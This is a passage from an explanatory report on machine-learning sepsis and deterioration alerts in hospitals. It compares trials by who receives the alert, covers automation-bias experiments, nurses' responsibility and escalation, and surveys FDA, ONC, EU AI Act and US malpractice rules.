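*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a small trial led by Shimabukuro in two US intensive care units, in which the charge nurse received a machine-learning sepsis alert by phone. Mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower than in the control group, a difference of about nine deaths among 142 patients. The control patients were monitored with the hospital's older rule-based detector, so the trial tested a new score as well as the way the hospital used it.

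Where the last column of the table gives two percentages, the first is for patients with the alert or advice. Ratios below 1 mean fewer deaths.

| Study | Recipient | Duty to respond | Design | Mortality result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | Ward nurses and physicians | Acknowledge; nurse notifies physician | Stepped-wedge trial | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Yale kidney alert | Prescribers | None enforced | Patients randomized | 8.9% and 8.9% |
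| Kaiser | Remote nurse, then rapid response nurse | Assess and document within 3 hours | Staggered launch, mostly not random | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Barnes-Jewish, 2011 | Charge nurse | Assess and phone physician | Wards randomized | 10.6% and 10.1% |
| Barnes-Jewish, 2013 | Rapid response nurse | Respond within 20 minutes | Patients randomized | 7.3% and 7.7% |
| Shimabukuro | Charge nurse | Start a sepsis evaluation | Patients randomized | 12.4 points lower |
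| Stanford sepsis pages | Crisis nurse and physician | Go to the bedside | Patients randomized | 6.2% and 6.8% |
| Mount Sinai | Ward team or rapid response team | None fixed | Four units compared | 0.76 (0.58–0.99) |
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Team's judgment | Before-and-after | Odds 18% lower |
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurse | Answer the pop-up | Before-and-after with forecast | 9.5%; forecast 11.4% |
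| CONCERN | Whole ward team | None | Units randomized | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| TREWS | Treating clinician | Confirm or dismiss | Quick and slow replies compared | 18.7% lower with quick reply |
| Stanford huddle | Nurse and physician | Hold a huddle | Regression discontinuity | 0.4 points lower (6.4 lower to 5.6 higher) |
| CHARTwatch | Charge nurse, physicians, palliative team | Follow a set response | Before-and-after with comparison units | 0.79 (0.50–1.24) |
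| Kidney action team | Specialists, who advise treating clinicians | None for treating clinicians | Patients randomized | No fall in death, dialysis or worse injury combined |
| STORM | Case review team | Review and document | Random start dates | Lower |

The results do not vary consistently with who receives the alert or whether they must respond. Alerts to nurses had some of the best results and some of the worst. Among large trials, the largest relative reduction in deaths came from CONCERN's icon, which staff could ignore, while a 20-minute response deadline at Barnes-Jewish made no visible difference to deaths.

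Study design and size explain more of the variation in results. Apart from the tiny intensive care trial, the randomized trials that sent alerts mainly to nurses found no fall in deaths, and the nurse programs with lower mortality were not randomized. Two of the three large randomized trials of alerts or icons in the record reported fewer deaths. A hospital that counted only randomized trials might therefore choose a display in the record, although it could find support for almost any route if it included the other studies.

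Counting a small trial that found nothing as evidence of no benefit would make both counts misleading. The second Barnes-Jewish trial was far too small to detect a benefit like Kaiser's. If ten hospitals whose systems had that benefit each ran a trial of the same size, about nine would find no significant fall in deaths.

The studies also measure different effects. Kaiser's estimate of a 3.8 percentage point difference in mortality is for having the program. For the TREWS cohort, Physician's Weekly gives an adjusted difference of 3.3 points, which is for answering an alert quickly, so a hospital can't add, rank or average the two figures.

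Published studies may also overrepresent successful systems. UCHealth's failed pilot with bedside staff became known through a newspaper, and other hospitals have probably dropped similar systems without reporting it.

### Reviews do not settle the choice

*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* covers ten evaluations of machine-learning systems in nursing and related care. In eight of them, the model's output went through nurses before the next action was taken. Five of the six nonrandomized studies reported at least one favorable result that chance was unlikely to explain. Results were more mixed in the four randomized or similarly allocated studies: two were favorable, one was imprecise and one showed no material effect. One of the favorable studies tested a chatbot for training nurses.

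In the study that found no material effect, four pediatric emergency departments switched from silent to visible septic shock alerts in random order. With visible alerts, 39.0% of children got the main early treatment, compared with 38.9% with silent alerts.

The review did not pool the studies' results because the systems, patients and outcomes differed too much. It treats the model and workflow as one intervention, including who receives the output and what that person then does. This describes the studies correctly, but it means that none of them estimates the effect of the recipient separately.

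Reviews of sepsis alerts have similar limits. Al-Juhani and colleagues included 11 emergency department studies, most of them tests on past records, and called the evidence on patient outcomes inconsistent. Taj and colleagues found that treatment became faster or more complete in all four sepsis studies they reviewed, but the reported effects on mortality came from the two nonrandomized ones, on TREWS and COMPOSER. The meta-analysis of 36 sepsis alerts compared machine learning scores with simple rules rather than comparing routes.

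ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a single figure for hospital deaths in a regional program in Britain's National Health Service, a 14% relative reduction among flagged patients. Those patients were also 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. Like the meta-analysis, these results may help a hospital decide whether to have an alert at all, but not whom to notify.

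Sorting the studies by recipient and pooling each group would not isolate the effect of the route, because hospitals that can afford remote nurses also tend to have other resources, and the pooled result for nurse routes would include the effects of those resources. The studies in the review of manual sepsis screening would also be nearly impossible to sort this way, because nurses or nurse technicians did the screening in 16 of the 17 studies and always had to notify another clinician.

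### Trials that could isolate the route

The easiest safeguard to add is a hidden-alert control, like those in SCREEN, the Yale kidney trial, both Barnes-Jewish trials and SEPTIC. It lets researchers compare patients who reached the threshold under the same conditions.

The second Barnes-Jewish trial came closest to isolating the effect of sending the score to a nurse, because both groups had access to the same rapid response nurse, whom the hospital already employed. A larger version of that trial would be more informative than another before-and-after study of a program that hires new nurses.

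Hidden alerts cannot separate the effect of a score from the effect of extra staff if a hospital introduces both at once. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* describes a hospital that started with an electronic sepsis alert and, in March 2013, added a team of one intensive care physician and one nurse, available at all hours. The treatment pathway stayed the same, so comparing the two stages comes closer to isolating the team's effect, although anything else that changed in 2013 would still affect the comparison.

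A factorial trial could separate the effect of the score from the effect of extra nurses by randomizing hospitals to the score, the extra nurses, both or neither. In an invented example, 200 of every 1,000 flagged patients die with neither. With the score alone, 195 die. With extra nurses who choose which patients to visit, 180 die, and when those nurses also receive the score, 165 die. The full program prevents 35 deaths, but the extra nurses alone would have prevented 20 of them. A before-and-after study of the full program would find the same 35, and the score would probably get credit for all of them.

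Such a trial would need many hospitals, because a hospital can't add a nurse for one patient and remove the nurse for the next. A cheaper option is to give two groups of hospitals the same number of additional nurse hours and vary only how the nurses work. One group would use the hours to screen alerts remotely, and the other would use them to visit flagged patients directly. Both would need the same model, threshold and treatment rules.

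Kaiser could test the effect of the remote nurse without hiring anybody. Its software could randomly send half of the alerts to the remote nurse and half straight to the rapid response nurse at the same hospital. The software would have to choose before the remote nurse read the chart, since nobody could ask a nurse who had recognized an emergency not to report it.

After a year, with 8,000 alerts on each path and a death rate of 16%, the trial could detect a mortality difference of about 1.6 percentage points. The screening step alone probably has a smaller effect than that. But the researchers would learn much sooner whether screening delays the bedside assessment, how many needless visits it prevents, and how often the remote nurse wrongly dismisses a patient who is getting worse.

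## Errors, authority and legal responsibility of the human reviewer

A nurse who reviews alerts can dismiss a correct one, which delays help for a patient who is getting worse, or accept a wrong score. If the score is too high, a stable patient may get unnecessary antibiotics or scans. If it is too low, staff may overlook a sick patient because nothing prompted them to check. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), counts accepting either kind of wrong score as automation bias.

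### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

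These results show how closely people follow a system they have learned to trust. Most deterioration alerts are false, so nurses learn to distrust them, and the mammogram figures probably overstate how often a nurse would accept a wrong high score. The figures may be a better estimate of how often a nurse would accept a wrong low score, because low scores are nearly always right.

Physicians also follow wrong advice from chatbots. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which a large language model's errors affected physicians' diagnoses.

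Experience may make reviewers less likely to follow bad advice and less likely to reject good advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a 2025 study of middle-ear infections, tested primary care physicians and medical students. Its automation bias index is above 1 if the advice tends to mislead people. The index was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for physicians with at least 11 years of experience. A second index is above 1 if people tend to keep a wrong diagnosis despite good advice. It was 1.1 for the students and 0.68 for the same group of physicians.

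Explanations have not reliably helped. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, the feedback included a yes-or-no decision and a heatmap showing which parts of the image influenced the AI. Correct feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6. At those rates, students would benefit overall only if the AI was right more than about 42% of the time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found two in which adding explanations or integrating the AI more closely into people's work did not change how much they relied on it.

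In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 experiment, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when software gave them correct advice and 40.0% when its advice was incorrect. They were somewhat more confident when the software was on, but their confidence was unrelated to whether its advice was correct. The paper describes the rise in confidence as significant, though its p value of 0.058 is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

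Warnings look more promising. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, another 2026 experiment, 175 university students pretended to be clinicians and classified tissue samples for an invented disease. Students who had been warned about errors picked up less of the AI's bias. Students with an average age of 18.5 are a poor stand-in for hospital staff, but a warning takes almost no effort to add.

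None of these experiments tested ward nurses with a deterioration score. Bedside nurses have an advantage over the radiologists because they can check the advice against the patient. Remote nurses are closer to the radiologists' position because they rely on the chart, which contains much of the data that produced the score. UC San Diego and RWJBarnabas show nurses the main reasons for a high score, but both tested the alert as a whole, so it is unclear whether the reasons help nurses recognize a wrong score.

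### Why nurses dismiss correct alerts

At the positive predictive value estimated for Kaiser, a nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would be right about four times in five. Experience on the ward then reinforces the habit of dismissing alerts. A nurse who finds the patient sitting up and eating learns within minutes that an alert was false, but may never hear about a wrongly dismissed patient, who might not collapse until the next shift. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, a 2020 article, describes nurses tiring of sepsis alerts about patients who clearly aren't at risk.

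Rarer alerts reduce alert fatigue but also give nurses less practice. At UC San Diego, if one alert in five was correct, each emergency nurse saw a true case about once every three months.

According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, staff can also lose trust in a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes no more than expected. A hospital can prepare its nurses by telling them before launch how many false alerts to expect for each true one. It can also tell them later what happened to the patients they cleared.

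Patients whom nurses clear after an alert still need attention. In the earlier example, 80 of every 1,000 patients trigger an alert and 14 of those 80 deteriorate. Suppose nurses recognize 80% of the 14 and correctly clear 80% of the other 66. They would clear about 56 patients in total, of whom about 3 would deteriorate. That 5% risk is still higher than the average patient's 2.9%, so it would make sense to put cleared patients on a rounding list like Duke Raleigh's for one more visit.

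### False reassurance from a silent system

In the same example, 920 patients never trigger an alert, and 15 of them deteriorate. The absence of an alert is correct more than 98% of the time, which could lead staff to stop checking, as the first 10 mammograms may have done. Yet those 15 patients are just over half of the 29 who deteriorate.

A system's silence should reassure a worried nurse only a little. Suppose the nurse estimates the surgical patient's risk of deteriorating at 20% because the patient is pale and winces when she moves, neither of which is in the record. If the system flags 49% of patients who will deteriorate and 6.8% of those who won't, it stays silent for 51% of the first group and 93.2% of the second. Silence is therefore 0.55 times as likely for a patient who will deteriorate as for one who won't. Multiplying the nurse's odds of 1 to 4 by 0.55 lowers the risk to about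 12%, which still justifies a call for help. The silence is even weaker evidence if the nurse hasn't yet entered the two o'clock readings.

Nurses often have information that the model lacks. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four Mayo Clinic units to rate their worry about each patient on a five-point scale, at the start of the shift and whenever something changed. Across 31,159 patient shifts, with 169 outcome events, the nurses' ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours.

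The design of the display affects how reassuring the absence of a warning is. CONCERN explicitly reassures staff with a green icon, whereas COMPOSER may give no alert only because it couldn't assess the patient. Kaiser's ward staff never see the scores, so a low score can't mislead them, but they may assume that a remote nurse would have called if anything were wrong.

The number of patients harmed this way is unknown. Kaiser's results are mildly encouraging, because mortality did not rise among patients who never triggered an alert. Under NEWS2, clinical concern overrides a low total, and a hospital could also apply this rule to any other score.

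### A duty to respond without the power to treat

Suppose the surgical patient does trigger an alert, and her nurse phones the surgical resident, who is in the operating room and doesn't call back. The nurse has done what the alert required, but the patient is still untreated. The record shows that the nurse knew about the danger at five past two, so the alert has increased the nurse's responsibility without giving the nurse any more authority to treat the patient.

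An escalation rule limits how long this can last by naming the next person to call and setting a deadline for calling them. In this case, the nurse might give the resident 15 minutes, then call the rapid response team, and then the attending surgeon if the team needs a decision from surgery. The nurse should not need permission for any of these calls. Orlando Health's policy already lets nurses call the rapid response team without permission.

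Such rules don't work if the next person can't prescribe either, or if nurses expect a reprimand for going over a physician's head. Standing orders make nurses somewhat less dependent on prescribers. In Ontario, they allowed the response team to give our patient fluids but not antibiotics.

A hospital can fairly hold a nurse responsible for examining the patient and reaching a prescriber by the deadline. The prescriber is then responsible for deciding whether to order antibiotics. To check whether the handover works, the hospital should measure the time from the alert to the prescriber's decision, not just the time to the nurse's note.

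### What nurses' organizations object to

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, has called for an immediate pause in introducing AI in health care. In early 2024, the union surveyed 2,300 members, and 60% disagreed that their hospitals would put patient safety first when introducing new technology (National Nurses United, 2024). About half said their hospitals used algorithms to rate acuity, or how much care each patient needs. According to *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 69% of nurses in the union's survey said such ratings did not match their own assessments.

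The survey covered union members, who may be more critical than other nurses, and a mismatch doesn't show who was right. Acuity ratings also differ from deterioration alerts. A rating that is too low could leave a ward short of nurses if managers use it for staffing, which helps explain the concern about workload.

The union also objects to nurses losing control over nursing decisions. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* argues that nurses should write care plans using their own judgment, and that automatic notes can miss important details. Bonnie Castillo, the union's executive director, told the US Senate that the algorithms are opaque and that nobody has to validate them externally. She also argued that the country has enough nurses, but too few who are willing to risk their licenses and their patients' safety.

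The American Nurses Association has asked for more nurse-led safeguards. Awesome Capital's *Nurses fret AI overreliance could erode care, call for more guardrails* (2026) reports on the association's April 2026 meeting of nursing leaders. The summary lists five concerns, starting with the erosion of professional judgment and critical thinking. One nurse in the more recent survey complained of "a tremendous loss of critical thinking in nurses". These are opinions, but a hospital could test them by hiding the alerts on randomly chosen shifts and checking whether nurses still find deteriorating patients as quickly as they did before launch.

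Nurses have also protested outside Kaiser. According to 404 Media, Kaiser said in a blog post that Advance Alert Monitor saves an estimated 500 lives a year. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't answer the nurses' complaint, because a program can save lives and still add to their work or weaken their judgment.

The program's design is a better answer to the complaint, because bedside nurses don't receive the alerts and the score doesn't specify what treatment the responding nurses should seek. UCHealth likewise presents its remote center as support for bedside nurses. The Wisconsin hospital phoned busy bedside nurses instead, so it would find the complaint much harder to answer.

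### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the Sepsis Watch nurses at Duke, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system largely outside their control fails. In her comparison, the human operator protects the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over.

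A remote nurse could end up in the same position. Suppose a nurse watching 500 patients dismisses an alert at three in the morning, and the patient dies at eight. The log records the nurse's name and the time of the dismissal. It may not record how many other alerts were waiting, or that most alerts like this one are false. It does not list the managers who chose the alert threshold and the number of nurses on duty.

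One argument for holding reviewers responsible is that clinicians already answer for decisions based on imperfect tests. A chest x-ray can miss pneumonia, so a physician who relies on one still has to consider the patient's cough and fever, and this is not usually considered unfair blame for the test's errors. Responsibility also gives reviewers a reason to look carefully. If nobody answered for dismissed alerts, more patients might wait for treatment.

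This argument works best for a physician who chooses a test, knows roughly how often it is wrong and can repeat it. A nurse doesn't choose the model or decide how many alerts arrive in an hour, and may not know the model's error rate. It is reasonable to hold the nurse responsible for a careless review, but managers should be responsible for a workload that makes careful review impossible.

### When US law treats an alert as a medical device

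The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Criterion 4 requires that health professionals be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6, 2026, and issued a minor correction on January 29. In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails Criterion 4 because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency previously applied this test under Criterion 3, that its overall approach hasn't changed,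 and that it still hasn't defined "time critical".

The FDA's examples give some idea of where it draws the line:

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Detects sepsis from patient information and sends an alert | Regulates it as a device |
| Uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to detect deterioration and sends an alert | Regulates it as a device |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
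| Predicts future cardiovascular events, with no such short deadline | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Does not intend to enforce device rules |

The last two positions apply only if the software meets the other conditions.

Adding a human reviewer therefore does not exempt an urgent alert. The FDA counts registered nurses as health professionals, but a nurse has no more time than a physician to study how a model works. Kaiser might argue that 12 hours' warning is long enough, though the 24-hour example suggests the FDA would disagree. Scores for slower decisions, such as Stanford's prediction of death within a year, have a better chance of exemption. Their users would still need a plain-language description of the model's inputs, development and validation, and a warning when data are missing.

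How often nurses take vital signs also affects whether the software is a device. Software that analyzes patterns from continuous or repeated measurements does not meet Criterion 1. The FDA generally doesn't treat routine, occasional vital signs as a pattern, but it does treat hourly readings as one. Readings every four hours fall in between. An automatic NEWS alert based on them might meet Criterion 1 and still be a device because it calls for an urgent response.

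The FDA cites one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference, to support its claim that urgency increases automation bias. The newer experiments confirm that clinicians follow wrong advice, but they compared correct with incorrect advice and did not test the effect of urgency.

The guidance is not binding, and it mainly concerns the software's maker. It doesn't require a hospital to choose a nurse over a physician or to respond within a set time. Its list of what a reviewer needs to know is still useful for designing a route. By that standard, Duke's pages should include a reason for the risk.

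### Transparency rules that end on December 28

Since January 2025, certified record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, the data behind it, its known risks and how well it performs. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks. To reduce the burden of certification, the federal health IT office (ONC) issued a final rule in October 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that removes both requirements. The Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the rule's main effective date as December 28, 2026, so the old requirements still apply in early December.

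ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers of the descriptions are the hospital's purchasing, governance and safety staff.

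For early warning systems, the commenters have the better argument, because the committee that decides how many alerts nurses get needs to read the validation study, even if the nurses don't. From December 28, hospitals will have to ask for this information in their contracts. The rule never specified who should receive an alert, so removing it doesn't affect that decision.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record overridden alerts and how long each review takes. It points to a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the figure to 84% by approving more than half of the requests the AI had not. Treatment requests are very different from bedside emergencies, but these figures became public only because someone had recorded both the AI's output and the reviewers' decisions.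 For a deterioration alert, the record should also include what the reviewer could see at the time and what later happened to the patient.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

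Neither duty applies to hospital risk scores yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems embedded in regulated products. Osborne Clarke's analysis of the original proposal put AI in medical devices in the later group, so a deterioration score regulated as a medical device would have until August 2028. An emergency triage tool might face the December 2027 date, because the Act lists emergency patient triage among its stand-alone high-risk uses.

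Once the rules apply, a hospital that names a nurse as the overseer will also have to give the nurse training, enough support to do the job and the authority to override the score. But a hospital could satisfy the Act with a nurse who can dismiss any alert but can't prescribe, which would leave the patient still waiting for antibiotics.

### Malpractice when staff follow or override a score

US malpractice law has no general rule that clinicians must follow a risk score. A patient who sues must show that the care fell below what a reasonably careful clinician with similar training would have provided, and that this caused harm. Following a low score is a weak defense if the patient was obviously getting worse. Overriding a high score is not negligent in itself, especially if the clinician examined the patient and recorded a good reason.

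Courts judge a nurse's conduct by the standard of other nurses. They may expect a nurse to notice a problem, report it and persist, but not to prescribe. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young man lost part of his leg after a cast cut off the circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could hold the hospital liable because its nurses had not checked the leg often enough. The court reasoned that if the physician failed to act, the nurses should have told the hospital authorities. A nurse who gets no answer from the surgical resident could face the same argument, and a clear escalation rule makes it easier to fulfill the duty to report further.

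The court also let the jury consider the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of proper care, though not as conclusive proof. If a hospital promises a bedside assessment within 20 minutes but employs too few nurses to provide it, a patient's lawyer may therefore be able to use that promise against the hospital. Hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of nurses they employ, and can also be liable for their own failures in staffing or supervision. The software's maker may face a separate claim. A nursing board can discipline the nurse regardless of the outcome in court.

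Alerts make delays easier to prove because the software records when each alert appeared and who opened it. The patient still has to show that an earlier response would probably have changed the outcome. That could be difficult for the woman on the surgical ward if she had a bowel leak that would have needed an operation even with an earlier response.

Few courts have ruled on machine-learning alerts, so much of the legal analysis here is inferred from older cases. It is unclear how a court would treat a hospital that knowingly chose a threshold that misses half of all deteriorations. The hospital could reply that a lower threshold would have produced more alerts than its nurses could answer, but it would need records showing that it had counted those alerts.
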